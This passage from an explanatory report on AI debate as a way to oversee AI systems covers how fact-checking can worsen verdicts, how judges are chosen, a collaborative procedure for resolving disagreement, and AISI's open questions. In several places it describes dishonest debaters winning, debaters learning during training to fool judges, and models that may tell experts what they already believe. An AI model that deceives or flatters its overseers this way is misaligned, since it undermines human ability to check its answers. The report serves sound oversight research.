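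Checking only some of the facts can make verdicts worse. In a 2026 experiment, two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about three invented continents. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters. Only the debaters could read the description of the continents, but the judge could use a fact-checking model to test whether the description supported a particular statement. The table shows how often the dishonest side won.

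| Questions allowed | Large judge | Small judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The experimenter read the debates in which checking had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. About 60% of the large judge's new mistakes came from the fact-checker contradicting a true or nearly true statement by the honest side. In one case, the judge asked whether a penalty had been paid without dispute. The fact-checker answered no, although the description said the penalty had been paid and didn't mention a dispute. About 80% of the small judge's new mistakes came from checking a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side and then trusting the rest of that side's case.

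The large judge was right 98% of the time without any checks, so the dishonest side must have argued poorly, and checks had little room to help. The perfect score with 20 questions comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the other entries. Still, people could easily make the small judge's mistake. An expert could make it worse by checking only the statements she expects to support her view. The opponent should therefore choose some of the checks, preferably of a step that the conclusion requires.

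### Choosing judges with less to give up

The simplest way to keep a judge's confident wrong belief out of a debate is to choose a judge who doesn't hold one. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, unsure judges gave up wrong answers nearly twice as often as confident judges did, and were no more likely to give up right ones. This is some reason to ask several qualified people, before the debate, how likely they think each answer is, and to choose the person closest to even odds.

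Judges with no firm opinion on a question often know less about the subject. In a dispute over a mathematical proof, the best judge might be someone from a neighbouring field who can check each step but has never published on the question. Such a person may still miss errors that a specialist would see. Choosing judges this way also fails if everyone who can follow the argument has learned the same wrong answer.

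Giving the debaters more chances to answer each other can also help a weaker judge. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues on training with mathematics problems, training with a weakened judge who also saw the solver's reply to the critic led to nearly the same accuracy as training with a normal judge who didn't. But in both cases the judge got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones at about the same rate during training, so the reply didn't stop the debaters from learning to fool the judge.

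### Having the systems settle their disagreement

Debaters can't concede, even when they can see that the other side is right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that lets them concede. Two AI models that disagree about a question look for the *crux*, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, for up to five turns. A weaker model reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

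Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 cases from three sets of very hard questions. In every case, the two models disagreed and one was right. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this procedure, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate and 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two models. On their own, they were right about 20% of the time.

The judges had very little to do with this result. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge almost always accepted their answer. That answer was often wrong, which the paper calls an "agreement trap". Always taking the stronger model's answer in each pair would have given the right answer 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the judges did. With stronger judges, the procedure lost its advantage over debate, which did about three points better.

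An expert who is sure of the opposite answer has little reason to accept such an agreement. If the models settle on the right answer about 62% of the time and the wrong one 38% of the time, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which would raise her credence in their answer from 5% to only 8%. She might learn more from the crux, since it could show her which of her assumptions the models reject.

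Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth. If a model is dishonest, they say, their method is as vulnerable as debate. It may be more vulnerable if both models have learned to tell experts what the experts already believe, since nobody then has a reason to object. A compromise would be to have the two models list what they agree on, identify the crux of their disagreement, and debate only the crux. The judge would face a single narrow question, and each side would still gain by exposing the other's mistakes.

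### Questions for cognitive scientists

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a list of problems it wants researchers to work on. AISI's *Cognitive Science* treats human error as a problem of designing a procedure that rewards good answers even though judges have limited attention, biases and odd priors. Its questions include some that Carro and colleagues began to answer, such as whether to weight judgements by confidence, pool them or let people discuss them first.

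AISI also asks whether giving each judge more time to reflect helps enough to justify collecting fewer judgements, what judges should ask a stronger model, and whether they ignore help from AI assistants or follow it uncritically. Another question is whether judges can recognise an untrustworthy AI expert from surface features such as tone, as people sometimes can with a human expert. A related problem is keeping judges alert when nearly everything they review is fine. An expert whose first opinion is right 95% of the time would also find it hard to stay alert.

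AISI also wants someone to retest *cross-examination*. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 that debaters could win by using ambiguous language, and proposed letting the opponent question a copy of the debater saved from earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to the later argument, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit. This could help with the ambiguous questions that caused half of the wrong verdicts Kenton and colleagues examined on common misconceptions. It is hard to test with human debaters, because nobody can copy a person partway through a debate.

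Two more of AISI's problems come from the theory of debate. Researchers have not yet tried the prover-estimator protocol on people, and AISI knows of no earlier work on whether small changes to what people see would produce very different verdicts. None of the problems on AISI's list is specifically about an expert who is sure of a wrong answer.

### Which remedy suits which error

| Judge's error | Remedy | Main cost or limit |
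|---|---|---|
| Careless mistakes that vary from judge to judge | Majority vote | More judging, and it magnifies shared errors |
| Blind spots that differ between judges | Diverse jury | Hard to find judges whose mistakes really differ |
| Guessing when unsure | Discard or review unsure verdicts | Can discard the verdicts in which an expert changed her mind |
| Being sure and wrong on many questions | Weight judges by past calibration | Needs questions with known answers |
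| Looking for flaws on only one side | Consider the opposite, use a checklist or hide the conclusion | Little or no testing in debates |
| A misunderstanding the honest side doesn't know about | Have the judge write down her reasons first | May make her first answer harder to give up |
| Being misled by ambiguous wording | Cross-examination | Hard to test with human debaters |
| A wrong belief that most experts share, on a question someone can test | Simulation, experiment or machine-checked proof | The judge must accept that the test matches the question |
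| A wrong belief that most experts share, on a question nobody can test yet | A qualified judge with no firm opinion | She may know less, and there may be nobody suitable |
| Being unable to follow the argument | Have the systems resolve their disagreement | Relies on honest systems, which may agree on a wrong answer |
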